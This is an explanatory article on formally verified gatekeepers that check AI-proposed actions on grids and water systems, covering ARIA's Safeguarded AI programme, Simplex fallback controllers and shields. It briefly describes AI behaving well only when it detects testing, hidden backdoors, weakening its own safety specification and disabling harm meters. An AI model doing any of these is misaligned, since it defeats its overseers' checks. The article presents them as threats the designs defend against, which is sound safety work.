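# AI gatekeepers of critical systems under formally verified mandates

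## What an AI gatekeeper with a verified mandate is

An AI gatekeeper is a system that stands between an AI and a piece of infrastructure, such as a power grid, a water network or a computer network, and lets through only actions that a program has proved acceptable. These actions make up the AI's verified mandate. People set the mandate in advance by describing mathematically how the infrastructure responds to actions and what must not happen to it. The method comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that uses proofs to establish properties of programs and machines. Chip designers and builders of aircraft controllers have used it for years, but its use to contain advanced AI is newer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of speculative research, put £59 million over four years into a programme on the idea, with grid balancing among the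 intended uses, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

The main reason to let an AI act on infrastructure is speed. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran their control connections over dedicated wires and now run them over the internet. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) warns that general-purpose AI puts sophisticated attacks on such systems within reach of more people. Defenders may then need to respond faster than control-room staff can. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Ammann expects verified AI to work faster and over larger systems than a human team alone, in domains that today need a person watching every step. This is a forecast by the programme's own director, and she cites no incidents in which defenders lost because they were slow.

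An AI with enough control to defend a system can also wreck it. If it can open circuit breakers to isolate a fault, it can open the same breakers and black out a city, through a misjudgement or because an attacker has taken it over. Requiring a human to approve each action reduces that danger but brings back the delay. A gatekeeper is an attempt to keep the AI's speed without having to trust the AI.

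### Proposing, checking and obeying

The design separates three roles. An AI proposes an action, a checker certifies or refuses it, and the equipment accepts only commands that come through the checker. If the AI can reach a pump by some other route, even a perfect checker can't block an unsafe command.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) applies this division to computing infrastructure. Because the AI agent may be compromised, misaligned or faulty, the design gives it no standing administrator credentials and lets it only submit proposals. Downstream systems accept changes only from the execution broker, a component that acts on a signed certificate, so the agent cannot skip the check by changing those systems directly.

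### A water tank

A water tank is small enough to work through by hand. Its level must stay between 20 and 90 units. Every hour the town draws between 5 and 15 units, and the pump can add anything from 0 to 25. Write *L* for the level now, *u* for the amount pumped and *d* for demand. Then

next level = *L* + *u* − *d*, with 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 25 and 5 ≤ *d* ≤ 15.

This line is the world model, a mathematical description of how the infrastructure and its surroundings respond to actions. The requirement that the level stay between 20 and 90 is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Without the world model, a checker could enforce rules about the command itself, such as "never ask for more than 25", but not rules about the water level.

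The model assigns no probabilities to demand. Demand can take any values from 5 to 15, in any order, and the guarantee has to hold for every such sequence. Economists and computer scientists call this lack of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether an action meets the specification relative to the model. Suppose the tank stands at 25 and the AI proposes to pump 5. If demand turns out to be 15, the level falls to 25 + 5 − 15 = 15, which is too low, so the verifier refuses. Pumping 10 leaves at least 20 and at most 30. Pumping 25, the pump's maximum, leaves at least 35 and at most 45. Everything from 10 to 25 therefore gets a certificate. The same two sums, one with the highest demand and one with the lowest, give the mandate at any level:

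| Level now | Pumping the verifier certifies |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 25 |
| 25 | 10 to 25 |
| 35 to 70 | 0 to 25 (anything the pump can do) |
| 80 | 0 to 15 |
| 90 | 0 to 5 |

The mandate restricts the AI only near the edges of the range. In the middle, the AI can choose what to do, for instance to pump when electricity is cheap.

Rejecting unsafe actions is not enough to keep the tank safe. If the verifier rejects the AI's proposal to pump 5 at level 25 and the pump then stands idle, the level could fall to 10, which is worse than what the AI proposed. The system also needs a source of acceptable actions, which in many designs is a fallback controller that is simpler and more strongly verified than the AI.

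### Why the next hour is not enough

A verifier that checked only one hour ahead could still certify an action after which no later action is sure to keep the level within limits. With a weaker pump that adds at most 10, pumping 10 at level 25 leaves at least 20, which is within limits. But if the level does fall to 20 and demand is again 15, even full pumping leaves 15, which is too low, so the mistake was made while the level was still within limits.

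A safe set rules this out. From every state in a safe set, some available action keeps the system inside the set, whatever the modelled disturbances do. With the original pump, the range from 20 to 90 is a safe set, and checking the two ends is enough to show this. At 20, pumping 15 leads to a level between 20 and 30. At 90, pumping nothing leads to a level between 75 and 85. At any level in between, mixing the two actions in proportion works. At 55, which is halfway, the mixture is to pump 7.5, and the next level is between 47.5 and 57.5. Because the model only adds and subtracts, the result of a mixed action is the same mixture of the results at the ends, and a mixture of two levels inside the range is also inside the range. The level can therefore be kept in the range hour after hour, indefinitely. With the weaker pump, no range is a safe set, because sustained high demand lowers the level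 by 5 units an hour even at full pumping.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment and computes the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. Its specifications can also include rules about sequences of events, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

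A safe set also lets the verifier judge whole plans. Suppose the level is 25 and the AI proposes to pump 10, then 15, then 5. The level would be between 20 and 30 after the first hour and between 20 and 40 after the second, but it could be as low as 10 after the third, so the verifier can approve only the first two hours. The controller in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) similarly simulates a series of proposed steps, stops at the first unsafe one, and commits the longest verified stretch that a further performance check allows. Its safety guarantee holds even if the source of the proposals is hostile.

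### The general definition

Real systems need more than a range and an inequality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general form, in which a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution expresses quantifiable risk, and the set expresses uncertainty about the probabilities. A safety specification takes a controller and a world model and returns a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range people fixed beforehand. For the tank, the value could be the highest probability that the level ever leaves its limits under any pattern of demand the model permits, and the only permitted result would be zero.

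Requiring zero risk of harm is often unrealistic. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, gives the example of a one in 10,000 limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The formula is short, but most of the difficulty is in defining "harm" in terms of the model's variables.

A verifier can check each command as it arrives, as in the tank example, or check an entire controller once, before anyone switches it on. The rule "pump 15 at any level up to 80, otherwise pump nothing" passes the second kind of check, so nobody needs to inspect its individual commands as long as the model of the tank is accurate. A large neural network is far harder to verify whole, which is one reason to check its outputs one at a time.

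### Why checking is easier than finding

This arrangement is useful because the checker can be less capable than the AI. Checking an answer usually takes much less work than finding it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime in turn and would need 23 divisions to find 83 and 97, but could check that answer with one multiplication.

A certificate is evidence of this checkable kind. A small, simple program can use it to confirm the guarantee without trusting whoever produced it. For the tank, the certificate can consist of four numbers: the limits, 20 and 90, and the pumping that works at each, 15 and 0. The checker does four sums and compares the results with the limits. The numbers must pass this check whether they come from a brilliant AI, a careless one or a malicious one.

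For larger systems the certificate is typically a function. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like quantity that always decreases, showing that the system settles. Finding one for a grid controlled by a neural network may be too hard for any human. Ammann proposes to leave the search to AI and keep the checker small, because such functions are far easier to check than to find. Checking still takes time, and a gatekeeper that runs out of time before it reaches a verdict has to treat the action as uncertified. For formal proofs in general, Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for people to read in full.

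An early example of this principle is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. It requires the supplier of an untrusted program to attach a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. The agent submits an action with a short certificate, which the recipient checks without repeating the agent's computation.

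*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents that build verified checkers, accepts that a checker may make one kind of error, rejecting a correct certificate. The system then does less than it could, but nothing false gets through. This error may still matter when the system controls a tank or a grid, because it can block a good action at the moment it is needed.

### How a proof differs from a test

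A proof covers every case the model allows, while a test runs the system on only some cases. Suppose engineers test a tank controller against a year of records in which demand never rose above 10. A controller that pumps 5 at level 25 passes, because the level never drops below 20. But the controller fails the first time demand reaches 11 at that level. The proof would have caught this, because the model allows for demand up to 15.

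More testing narrows the gap slowly. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is uncertain, because a car that fails at random once per million miles on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of a clean million miles. It also no longer holds if conditions change, for example if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. Testing is even less reliable against adversaries, who look for the cases that testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

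There is no sharp line between testing and proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification from level 0, no guarantee, through improvised tests at level 1 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. But a test on real equipment can reveal that the model is wrong, which no level of proof can do. If the town one day draws 20 units, more than the model assumes, the tank may run low even though the proof is still valid.

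### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, it includes the bounds on demand, the limits of 20 and 90, the checker, the computer that runs it, the level sensor and the pump. The arrangement is designed to keep the AI out of the trusted base. If the sensor reads 35 when the true level is 25, the verifier will certify pumping nothing, and the level could fall to 10. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* acknowledges the equivalent weakness in computer networks. Its checks catch unsigned or malformed evidence, but false evidence with a valid signature from a compromised source can get through.

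The specification also needs protection, because, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes, an AI under pressure to deliver proofs may weaken it until it is trivial. If the AI changed the tank's lower limit from 20 to 10, for example, pumping 5 at level 25 would get a valid certificate. In the paper's design, a specification therefore joins the trusted base only after human review, and the implementing agents may not alter it afterwards.

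### Four views of its worth

Dalrymple and colleagues think verified mandates could make AI trustworthy enough for real authority in safety-critical settings, including the protection of infrastructure. A more modest position, close to that of Alshiekh and colleagues, is to leave the controller untrusted and rely on a small checker around it. Sceptics object that proofs apply to systems of symbols and will not yield strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near term, as *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues. Ammann now prioritises using AI to build verified software and hardware, which would strengthen the infrastructure before anyone gives an AI control of it.

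## The case for giving verified AI real authority

Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI with comparable power over people's lives to meet a standard at least as strict. Developers would have to show that a system is safe, and failing to find faults would not be enough. An AI that met this standard could balance a grid or defend a water system without a person approving each action.

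Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory adds to experience. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering, though better materials and inspection probably helped too.

### Why good test results are not enough

AI developers mostly rely on two kinds of test. In evaluations, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both leave most inputs untried. Dalrymple adds that users build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, creating far more situations than any tester can cover.

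More testing may not show whether an AI is safe, because its behaviour in tests may not be a fair sample of its later behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model trying to get past its evaluators could look for signs that it is being tested and behave well whenever it finds them. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. In both cases, the model could pass more tests without being any safer. Dalrymple therefore wants a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome is below a fixed limit.

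In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that, since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a capable hostile AI may find it. If the property has a proof, they argue, an AI can't violate it however intelligent it is, because it can't do what is provably impossible.

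The argument shows that every safe system has a proof of its safety, but even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. People may therefore have a safe system without a proof, so calling proof the "only path" is too strong. The point about evidence is stronger, because an attacker can fake reassuring test results but not a valid proof of a false theorem.

### How strong the guarantee has to be

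Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. They don't apply the scales to a power grid, but most of the levels are easy to interpret for one.

| Level | World model | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data | A controller learns from past operating records, and nobody writes down how the grid behaves |
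| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts frequency and line loads without equations that anyone can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | AI proposes grid models, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to the standard equations |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have audited in full | Engineers go through every equation and failure rate |
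| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | A proof connects the simplified equations for lines and generators to the laws of electromagnetism |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The control software never opens a breaker without a valid key, whatever the grid does |

Level 5 suits few properties. Nobody can prove that a grid will keep supplying power in every possible world, because in some of them a storm brings down every line. One system can mix levels, with strict models of the equipment and looser ones of the people who use it. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as the water tank example does for demand.

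| Level | Safety specification | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller only minimises cost |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | Control-room staff rate how risky its plans look |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Avoid dangerous blackouts", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Frequency stays in its band and no line exceeds its rating |
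| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | "No hospital loses power", with a network deciding what counts as a hospital |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts rules for each substation, and engineers approve them |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | People define all the harm a power cut can do, including to patients on ventilators at home |
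| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The rules also settle every trade-off with cost, fairness and the climate |

Grid engineers could write level 3 rules today, because they can measure frequency and line loads. But an AI could keep every line within its rating by cutting off power to a city. The more an AI can do, the more ways it has to satisfy a narrow rule while causing harm the rule doesn't cover.

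The lowest levels of the verifier scale offer no guarantee or only improvised tests. At level 2, every supplier's grid controller faces the same storms and faults, and at level 3 a program varies them at random. Levels 4 and 5 search for a storm that causes a blackout, and level 5 also uses the controller's internal states. A level 6 search would cover every case if it ran forever, and level 7 concentrates first on the most likely dangers. Level 8 adds a figure for how much remains unchecked, so engineers can stop after a week and know how complete the search was. Level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, which for a grid might be 1 in 1,000 over a winter, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

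*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines guaranteed safe AI as requiring a world model and a mathematical specification, which rules out systems that have only learned from past data or won the approval of human judges. The definition allows verifiers at levels 6 and 7, whose estimates become correct only in the limit. The paper's stricter threshold for a strong guarantee, level 8, makes more sense for authority over a grid, because an operator has to decide today whether to switch the controller on. A high level on one scale also can't make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a black-box simulator doesn't show that the simulator matches the real grid.

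Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for occasional failures in an accurate model. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model's chance of being wrong in each is at most ε, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a grid model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, even a perfect proof then gives only 92 per cent confidence that the system will stay safe. To get above 99 per cent, the hourly chance has to fall to about 1 in a million.

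Critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can challenge them. They also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if accurate models are possible, so the guarantee is feasible wherever the danger is serious. This second reply is weaker because an attacker only needs to predict the grid well enough for one plan to work, and can adjust that plan along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

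### From a model to a working controller

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA starts with the world model. AI systems of roughly human ability read scientific papers, spreadsheets, design drawings and sensor records, and propose pieces of a mathematical model. Human experts question them and review each change, much as programmers review changes to shared code. Similar systems help people turn their decisions about acceptable risk into a specification. People must be able to understand and audit both the model and the specification, because every later proof depends on them.

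Another AI then searches for a proof that a controller meets the specification. This AI can be far more capable than any human, because a small verified program checks any proof it finds.

Most neural networks are too complicated to prove much about, so under this plan engineers train the controller to be easy to verify as well as good at its job. When the verifier finds a storm in which the controller breaks a rule, they use that storm as training data for the next attempt. They can also prune the network or train a smaller one to imitate it. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code after training, since code is easier to verify. They argue that neural networks are good at learning because small changes to their parameters can steadily improve them, and that this advantage ends when training does. AI could translate what the network has learned into code, but this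 may be the hard part, since it requires extracting the method from the network first.

The last element is a backup policy, the fallback controller of the previous section. In a later revision of the plan, Dalrymple asks for one that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. In one scheme he cites, the verifier must show before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately, because the previous step's check has already shown that the backup can recover from the current state.

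Formal verification has always needed scarce specialists, and the plan relies on AI to do much of their work. This is more plausible than it was in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The experimenters estimated that this would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. However, proving a grid controller safe is a different task, and ARIA has since shifted the programme towards tools and cybersecurity.

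### A limit on harm, in symbols

The plan's example of a specification is the 1 in 10,000 limit on harm that the AI causes. Dalrymple writes it with a comparison between two versions of events, and in slightly simpler notation it reads:

Pr_ω [ there is a person *v* with Harmed(*v*, AI, ω) and not Harmed(*v*, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for everything the controller can't choose, such as the weather and equipment faults. The model runs each ω twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. A case counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but unharmed in the second.

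Suppose engineers consider 100,000 equally likely storms. The AI prevents harm in 45 of them and harms someone new in 8 others. It passes because 8 in 100,000 is below the limit. If it instead caused new harm in 12 storms, it would fail, even though it would still prevent harm in 45. The formula does not count the harm the AI prevents. It also counts a storm in which the AI harms one extra person the same as a storm in which it harms a million.

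Much depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the AI replaces the existing controls and is compared with a grid that has no controls at all, it would cause hardly any harm by this definition, because almost any disaster would have happened anyway. A sensible comparison would keep the old control system running. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an alternative that compares each outcome with a normal or default one. If the default is that the power stays on, a controller that could have prevented a blackout and didn't can count as causing harm.

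### A certificate for a probability

Proving such a limit means bounding the chance that something goes wrong at any time in the future. One way to do this is to find a function *V* that gives each state a number measuring its danger, and that meets three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its value now.

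If *V* is 0.001 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001. To see why, suppose the system freezes if it becomes unsafe. *V* never rises in expectation, so after any number of steps its expected value is still at most 0.001. Let *p* be the chance that the system has become unsafe by then. *V* is at least 1 in unsafe states and never negative, so its expected value is at least *p*. Therefore *p* is at most 0.001, however many steps pass.

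Mathematicians call a random quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale, and Dalrymple hopes to use certificates of this type, among others. The safe set from the tank example is the special case where *V* is 0 inside the set and 1 outside.

For a worked case, imagine a grid with some spare generators, which is unsafe when none is left. Each hour it loses a spare with probability 1/11 and gains one with probability 10/11. Let *V* be 1 with no spares, 0.1 with one, 0.01 with two, 0.001 with three, and so on. With three spares, the expected value an hour later is

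(1/11) × 0.01 + (10/11) × 0.0001 = 0.001,

which is exactly the current value. The same sum works for any number of spares, so a grid that starts with three has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever running out. The checker has to confirm only this one-step rule and never needs to simulate the future. The certificate also remains valid if nobody knows the exact chance of losing a spare, as long as it never exceeds 1/11. It doesn't cover a storm that destroys three spares at once.

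Real grids can't add spares without limit. If this one can hold only three, the expected value of *V* from three spares is about 0.0018, and the certificate fails. This is the right result, because three losses in a row are bound to happen eventually. A guarantee for a limited time is still possible, because the expected value rises by at most 0.00082 an hour. The chance of running out within a day is therefore at most 0.001 + 24 × 0.00082, or about 2 per cent. Dalrymple's revised plan also aims for guarantees over a finite period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system not reverified by the end of its period should shut down or move to a safe mode.

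### Bengio's guardrail

All this assumes that people can agree on a model good enough to prove things about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what a gatekeeper can do when several theories of the world fit the data. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. In a vote, the majority can overrule the member that correctly predicts a disaster. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but that member may be a theory that the data make very unlikely.

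Their guardrail weighs the two considerations. For each theory τ, it multiplies the theory's plausibility given the data *D* by the probability of harm the theory predicts for the proposed action. It picks the theory with the largest product,

P(τ | *D*) × P(harm | action, τ, *D*),

and rejects the action if that theory's own probability of harm is above a limit. Suppose an AI proposes to open a breaker, and the limit is 5 per cent.

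| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The load shifts smoothly | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| One line may overload | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| An overload spreads across the grid | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

An average over the theories gives a 3.6 per cent chance of harm, so a vote would allow the action. The guardrail uses the third theory, which gives a 60 per cent chance, and blocks the action. If further data cut that theory's plausibility to 0.005, the product of its plausibility and its chance of harm falls to 0.003. The second theory then has the largest product, and the guardrail allows the action at an estimated risk of 2 per cent.

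Bengio and colleagues prove that this way of choosing a theory becomes reliable with enough data. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, and the true theory is on the list with some initial plausibility, then after some point the chosen theory never understates the true risk. The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes. If the cascade theory were true but misleading early data had lowered its plausibility, the guardrail would approve an action with a 60 per cent chance of harm. Grid data are also not independent draws from an unchanging source, since demand and equipment change. For such data, Bengio and colleagues derive a separate bound that holds only with a certain probability, and a tighter bound is less likely to hold.

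This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a formal definition of harm. The guardrail can learn from data what counts as harm and stay cautious where the meaning is unclear. The authors leave the source of such data to future work. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm, as an AI on a power grid might by disabling the meters that report power cuts.

ARIA allowed this approach when Dalrymple revised the programme to accept verifiers from level 7 upwards, one step below the threshold for a strong guarantee. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the guardrail paper, then made the idea part of a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. Such a system could judge an agent's proposals without having goals of its own. It would still need good estimates of the probabilities in the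 formula, and Bengio and colleagues list getting them among their open problems.

### Whether rivals would wait for it

Dalrymple's largest claim for verified AI is that rival developers could rationally agree to hold back all other AI until they can use verified AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. He argues that this could work if the defence were ready within 15 years and developers could earn more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

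He supports this with a game between two players who each choose safe or mainstream AI. A score of 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and an accident scores 0 for everyone. He assumes that mainstream AI ends in an accident half the time and safe AI 0.6 per cent of the time, and that a player who chooses safety alone wins the race only 5 per cent of the time. For a 10-year wait with 16.9 per cent of the value along the way, the expected scores are:

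| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the rival's choice, whether that is safety or racing, so mutual safety and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. With these scores, a player should choose safety only if the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. Better technology would make the agreement possible but wouldn't be enough to produce it.

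The length of the wait matters much more than the income during it. Dalrymple discounts future value at 5.33 per cent a year, so 48 per cent of the discounted total comes after a 14-year wait. Earning 5 per cent of the usual value during those years adds less than 3 percentage points. With that income and his other numbers, mutual restraint barely holds for a 14-year wait and fails for a 15-year wait, where staying in the agreement scores 0.48 and breaking it scores 0.50.

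The result also depends on the 50 per cent chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption, not as an estimate from evidence. Below about 34 per cent, a player does better by breaking the agreement even when the rival keeps it. A player who puts the chance at 10 per cent would expect 0.89 from racing alone and 0.66 from mutual restraint. The players most willing to race are probably those who think the danger is small, so the argument is weakest for them.

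The game assumes that verified AI can provide the defence. Secure grids and water systems would deprive a rogue AI of some targets, but it could still attack in other ways, such as by releasing a pathogen. Dalrymple does not estimate how much verified infrastructure would be enough.

Each rival would also need to know that the other was keeping the agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues compare certificates to the inspections behind nuclear treaties, because each side can check the other's proofs without having to trust the other side. But a certificate that a particular system meets the agreed rules doesn't rule out that its owner is secretly running another one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to prevent this with hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof of compliance, which would require everyone able to make powerful chips to cooperate.

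## The case for a small checker around an untrusted controller

Control engineers often have to rely on a component that nobody can verify. They usually verify something small around it that keeps the whole system safe whatever the component does. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient recovering from surgery who can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe even if the patient presses the button all day. Similarly, an airliner's autopilot meets the highest certification level, but the flight guidance software that steers it is too complex to reach that level. On this view, an AI that controls infrastructure is another component that nobody can verify.

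Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow and simple. The system runs the fast program under a timer and lets it rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs late, the system uses the slow one. The output is therefore always correct, and it arrives quickly whenever the fast program works.

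Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the finished answer. With a physical system, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified main controller with a verified fallback controller and a small decision module that chooses between them. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, always keeps the system within its limits. The recoverable states form a safe set, like the range from 20 to 90 for the water tank, but this set depends on which fallback is used.

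Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the switching rule. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) the predicted next state, *R* the set of recoverable states and *b*(*x*) the fallback's command. Then the decision module applies

*u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, and *b*(*x*) otherwise.

A system that starts in *R* never leaves it. The module accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in *R*, and the fallback's command leads to one by the definition of *R*. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. This is a large advantage for AI controllers, which developers retrain often.

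A driverless train is approaching the end of a track, and its brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second. From speed *v*, it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop. With *s* metres left, it can stop in time only if 2*s* − *v*² is at least zero. Suppose the AI commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second every second.

| | Speed (m/s) | Metres left | 2*s* − *v*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 18 | 200 | 76 |
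| After accelerating for one second | 19 | 181.5 | 2 |
| After accelerating for another second | 20 | 162 | −76 |
| After braking for that second instead | 18 | 163 | 2 |

The decision module allows the first acceleration and blocks the second. It then brakes, and the train stops a metre short of the end. If it had allowed the second acceleration, a crash would have become unavoidable with 162 metres of clear track left.

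### Finding the recoverable states

One formula describes every recoverable state of the train. For larger systems, finding such a description is the hard part. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses an ellipsoid, the set of states where *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1 for a suitable matrix *P*, and lets any unverified controller run while the system stays inside it. It is easy to check whether a state is inside the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid may leave out many states from which the fallback could recover.

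*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of switching as soon as the system comes within a margin of the edge. The margin depends on how much the state can change in one time step. If the train's top speed is 25 metres per second, 2*s* − *v*² can fall by at most 100 in a second. A rule with a margin of 100 would start braking when this value is 76 and block the first acceleration in the table, although it was safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off in more refined methods that look one control period ahead. These methods need little computing time but become conservative when the underlying certificate is restrictive.

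Engineers can also avoid describing the whole set of safe states. Hobbs and colleagues simulate the fallback from the state that the proposed command would lead to. If the simulated system stays within limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a stopped train, the command can go ahead. This works for systems too complicated for a formula, and when the equipment changes, engineers only have to update the simulation. But the longer the recovery takes, the less accurate the simulation is likely to be.

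Simulation also allows the use of an unverified fallback. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the fallback proposes a recovery plan and the system checks it at runtime. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks guiding groups of F-16s sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The guarantee depends on the check and the model, so neither controller needs its own proof.

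### A game against the environment

A shield is a checker that a program derives from the safety rules and a rough model of the environment. The same computation produces the safe alternatives, whereas Simplex needs a fallback from the start. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to AI that learns by trial and error.

As in the earlier example of a car heading for a cliff, the program treats control as a game. In each round the environment makes a move, such as a change in the water level, and the controller answers with an action. The controller loses if the system ever breaks a rule. To find the safe set, the program starts with all states that break no rule. It then removes each state in which some move by the environment leaves the controller without an action that leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing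 left to remove. If *W* is the set that remains, *g* the current state, *l* the environment's move and δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) the state that action *a* leads to, the shield permits

{ *a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W* }.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply this to a 100-litre hot water tank. While its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The tank must not run dry or fill up, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres or above can reach 100, so those states are unsafe. With two seconds left, 96 or above is unsafe, and with three, 94 or above. The shield therefore never opens the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the valve rule and the possible inflow, so no engineer had to write it down. The full game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced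 the shield in less than a second.

The shield can give the AI a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or wait for its choice and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement works even with an AI that nobody can retrain. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it forbids an action only when taking it would let some environment consistent with the model force a violation.

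In the simulations, shields reduced performance very little. Learning programs with a shield found the best way to run the tank sooner than those without one. A car with a shield never hit a wall, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding made no difference to scores in a submarine video game. These were small problems with good models. A vaguer model makes the shield more restrictive. If engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 10 litres a second, the shield would have to keep the valve shut above 69 litres instead of 93.

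A wrong model is worse, because it can lead the shield to permit every action. This happens once the tank does something the model rules out, for example because a pipe bursts. The shield guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model, so the game counts any such event as a win for the controller. A real installation would need a runtime monitor to detect the mismatch and hand control to a fallback.

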